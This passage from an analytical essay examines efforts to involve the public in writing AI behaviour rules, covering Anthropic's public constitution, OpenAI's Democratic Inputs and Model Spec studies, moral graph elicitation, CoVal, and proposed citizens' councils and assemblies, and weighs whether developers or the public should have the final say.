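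Merging kept ideas from gaining extra influence just because many people had typed them. But it also gave ideas people cared about deeply the same weight in the constitution as ideas they merely accepted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. They left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

About half of the public's ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

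Participants mostly agreed with one another. The median statement had a *polarization index* of 0.25, on a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split). For example, a statement scores 0.25 if 80% agree, 5% disagree and the rest pass. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides. That is optimistic, because it's easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. They also point out that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it, and participants saw no examples of model behavior that might have revealed such disagreements.

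### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored almost the same on a standard test of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found no significant difference in helpfulness. On a scale meant to measure harm, the models differed by 22 points, so one won about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this scale inconsistently, so it is unclear which model raters found safer.

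The models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model fell back on stereotypes when asked questions that the accompanying text didn't answer. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. The improvement for disability was comparatively large, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists are confident it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model declined more often when asked for political opinions. Huang and colleagues think both habits come from the public's emphasis on objectivity, which favors using evidence when it exists and holding back on questions of opinion.

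These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the public's involvement made the model better, because an expert who thought of accessibility could have added the same principle. The researchers also didn't measure how faithfully the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that this had not been investigated for Constitutional AI in general.

The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic hadn't promised to use it. But Anthropic later chose at least one idea from the public process for its widely used Claude 3 models. When it released them in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research.

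### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants

The Collective Intelligence Project had also announced OpenAI as a partner for its alignment assemblies. The project wanted to give companies public input within months because it feared policymakers would take years. In May 2023, OpenAI started its own program, Democratic Inputs to AI, which offered ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said from the start that it didn't intend the experiments to be binding, at least for the time being.

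One team developed generative social choice, a method for producing a short list of statements that represents a population. Another had people judge particular cases instead of writing general principles. This avoids a weakness of the Anthropic experiment, because someone who approves of respect in general must decide what a respectful answer to a specific question looks like.

OpenAI reported on the program in January 2024. Some teams had found that people's views changed often, even from day to day, and others had trouble recruiting people with poor internet access. Teams that tried to represent everyone's views also struggled to produce one clear recommendation. OpenAI set up a team called Collective Alignment to continue the work, but kept all decisions for itself.

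### Asking which value is wiser

One of the ten grants helped Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman develop *moral graph elicitation*, which they described in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They think preferences and slogans are poor guides to what people value, and that people can recognize a wiser value than the one they started with.

They tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks a chatbot for advice. The process had three steps:

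1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how the AI should respond and why. It tries to get from a position, such as opposition to abortion, to the value behind it, which it describes as a list of things to pay attention to when making the choice.
2. Participants read short AI-written stories about a person who used to act on one value in this situation and now acts on another. They judge whether the person has become wiser.
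3. The researchers combine these judgments into a *moral graph*. Each value is a point, and an arrow leads from one value to another if people tend to judge the second one wiser in that context.

A developer would then train a model to act on the values that most arrows point to, which may not be the most common ones. Suppose 90 participants want the chatbot to pass on the teaching of the girl's church, and ten want it to help her work out what her faith means to her. If most of the 90 judge the second approach wiser after reading about it, that approach ranks higher in the graph, even though the church's teaching would win a count of first answers by 90 to 10.

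Klingefjord and colleagues report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming these people as experts. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't ranked highest.

The judgments of wisdom may depend heavily on the stories, though. A language model writes each story, about someone who grew from one value to another, and the persuasion experiments suggest that such a text could influence readers. Showing half the participants a story in which the change goes the other way would help measure this influence. The judgments could also form a cycle, as the preferences of Ann, Ben and Cara did, leaving the graph with no wisest value.

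The high approval is encouraging, but participants approved of a process and a graph. The paper did not train a model on the graph, so they never saw how a chatbot trained on it would answer the girl. They might find that answer less fair than the graph.

### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI trains its models to follow a set of written rules called the Model Spec. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which influenced some changes. In August 2025, *Collective alignment* described a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

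Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to reflect different opinions about the ideal response. Participants also explained their rankings and rated possible criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

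The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' partly because it had learned what people usually like. OpenAI could test this by running the same ranker without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the Model Spec would explain little of it. Agreement could also be much lower than the 80% average on the disputed topics, where public input matters most.

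OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the rules closer to participants' views. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they increased the ranker's agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The automated method missed that participants would want a model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. However, no researcher could read a million people's responses this carefully.

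The proposals finally went through internal review, where OpenAI adopted some and rejected or postponed others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting company's summary, gives three examples:

| Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | OpenAI clarified that the model may write it about any topic, including a particular politician or party, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics |
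| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many participants wanted to allow more of it, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Many participants supported it and OpenAI agreed in principle, but it postponed the change to work on safeguards |

In these examples, OpenAI changed its rules right away only where the public asked it to state more clearly what it already allowed. This matches its stated policy that changes to its higher-ranking rules are less likely to succeed. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

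### What developers have done since

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria that participants in this study wrote and rated for 986 requests. For a request about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average wanted arguments on both sides and rated a one-sided stance as something to avoid. They also favored a brief introduction to how the idea arose.

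A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request and leaves out any that conflict. For the question about basic income, it keeps the demand that the answer present both sides and drops the request for an introduction. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also published the full set so that other researchers can see which views the shorter version omits.

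Even the full set gives some criteria more influence than others. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from one person. The formula therefore tends to give more weight to the criteria the researchers supplied, which many people rated, than to a criterion a participant wrote, which only that participant rated.

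In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Averages commonly predict a group's choices better than those of its individual members, but a model trained on these scores would still often give people an answer they liked less. Hitzig and colleagues present the data as a tool for examining models, and OpenAI isn't committed to following it.

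The rules that developers published in 2026 are still company documents. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, including feedback from organized efforts to collect democratic input. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Frazier (2026) writes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or the equivalent documents at other leading companies.

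Public input has also been limited to one part of development. Participants in Anthropic's experiment influenced the constitution, but not the text the model first learned from or the ratings that taught it to be helpful. Bachmann and colleagues, who want public input throughout development, cite a framework that distinguishes levels of democracy in AI, from minimal consultation to substantive control. By that standard, Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's study were consultations.

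### A council that chooses constitutions

Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three model constitutions, and any company that wanted to sell AI to the federal government would have to train its model on one of them.

The council would select constitutions rather than write them. AI companies, universities and nonprofits could submit candidates, as could members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would analyze the candidates and test how models trained on them perform. CAISI could also reconvene the council if AI systems changed so much that a constitution no longer worked.

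Random selection keeps companies and parties from choosing the council's members, but it doesn't guarantee every group a seat. In a simple lottery for 100 seats, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of getting none. Only 9% of the people interviewed for Meta's weekend-long deliberative poll took part, and those willing to serve on the council for two years might be even less typical.

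The training would give members more expertise than participants had in any of the earlier projects. It could also let outsiders influence members, because experts from government and industry would compile the materials and CAISI would vet them. A company could gain influence more directly by submitting its own constitution. If the council chose the current rules of three large companies, each could keep training its models as before, now with public approval. Letting members amend the candidate constitutions before choosing would reduce this risk, but Frazier gives that power only to later councils.

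The enforcement mechanism is the strongest part of the proposal. Companies could ignore the council if they gave up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard. However, the government would need to check that a model follows its constitution. Developers can't yet guarantee this, and OpenAI says its released models don't fully reflect the Model Spec. CAISI would therefore have to decide how many violations to tolerate, which could matter as much as the choice of constitution. An administration that disliked the council's choices could also pressure CAISI or change the procurement rules.

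### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Other proposals concern decisions that no single country can make. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments (Landemore, 2026). It would address how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI, rather than how a chatbot should behave. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, also worked on the Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies.

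They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a *stag hunt*. In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. The table gives invented payoffs for one company in a race with a single rival:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The company does best by slowing down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. In the ten-dollar game, by contrast, a person gains by keeping the money whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance about one another more than they need coercion. Outside evaluators could verify that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but evaluators who work with the companies and apply risk limits the companies set won't convince a rival government.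 The assembly is meant to help provide a witness that all sides find credible.

This depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and assurance would achieve nothing without penalties. Landemore and Tang argue that a lead isn't worth that much, because it is temporary and could ruin everyone. A government that expects a lasting military advantage from AI may disagree, and an assembly would then have to change the government's mind or rely on someone else to impose penalties.

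Selecting members would be harder than for a national council. In an assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. Both governments might question a verdict reached mostly by people from elsewhere, although that independence could also make the assembly credible. The organizers would need to recruit freely in countries that restrict political speech and protect members from pressure at home. Members would also need information about unreleased models, much of which only the companies have.

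The Citizens' Track on AI, an existing campaign, takes a more modest approach by seeking to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and the organization Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

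Many local assemblies could include people whom a single global body would miss, and would be harder for one company to capture. But communities that organize their own assemblies aren't a random sample of the world, and somebody has to summarize what they say. The forum they hope to influence has no power over developers, so even if governments there accepted every recommendation, they would still have to pass national laws.

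Tang often describes an example from Taiwan of how that can work. In 2024, when Tang was digital minister, the government sent text messages to randomly chosen people, inviting them to discuss online advertising fraud, including fake celebrity endorsements. After 447 people had deliberated in small groups by video, officials drew on their proposals for a law that requires platforms to verify advertisers. Parliament passed it that summer. The assembly had no authority of its own, so its proposals became binding only where the law adopted them. Because hardly anybody defends this kind of fraud, the case doesn't show that a government would enact a recommendation against its own interests.

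An opinion poll would be much cheaper than any of these assemblies. But Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals. A poll can show that people want AI regulated without showing which rule they would accept once they knew its drawbacks.

### Who should have the last word?

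Developers have some good reasons for keeping the final decision. The participants in OpenAI's study judged one request at a time. They didn't see how a rule that seems harmless in one conversation could enable manipulation across millions, or whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended. OpenAI's reviewers considered both. Participants also didn't have to weigh principles against each other, such as adults' access to erotica and children's safety.

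Speed is another reason. OpenAI tries to keep the Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, while Frazier's constitutions would normally last two years. A company that discovers a dangerous loophole can't wait for a council to meet. OpenAI also had only 1,000 participants, all of whom read English, so it could hardly claim that people worldwide had approved a change.

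Most of these reasons support giving the public better information rather than less power. A council that serves for two years could see evidence of misuse, hear from the company's safety staff and vote on trade-offs. It could also set general principles and leave urgent fixes to the developer. The objection that 1,000 people from 19 countries don't represent the world also applies to the employees who approve the Model Spec.

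Developers also have a financial interest in people using their models, and they can describe a commercial choice as a technical necessity. Bachmann and colleagues worry that technical arguments could override public input in this way.

The dispute over tailored political content shows why neither side's case is complete. The public wanted fewer restrictions than OpenAI did, so giving the public the last word would have removed a safeguard. But the British persuasion experiments found that using personal information made AI less than one point more persuasive, which suggests that the danger may be smaller than OpenAI fears. An informed council could have examined this evidence and might have sided with either the public or OpenAI.

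A possible compromise is to let the developer temporarily block a public decision if it publishes its reasons. The council would then vote again. The developer could keep a permanent veto for narrowly defined cases, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI already publishes some of the changes it refuses, along with its reasons, but nobody outside the company can overrule it.
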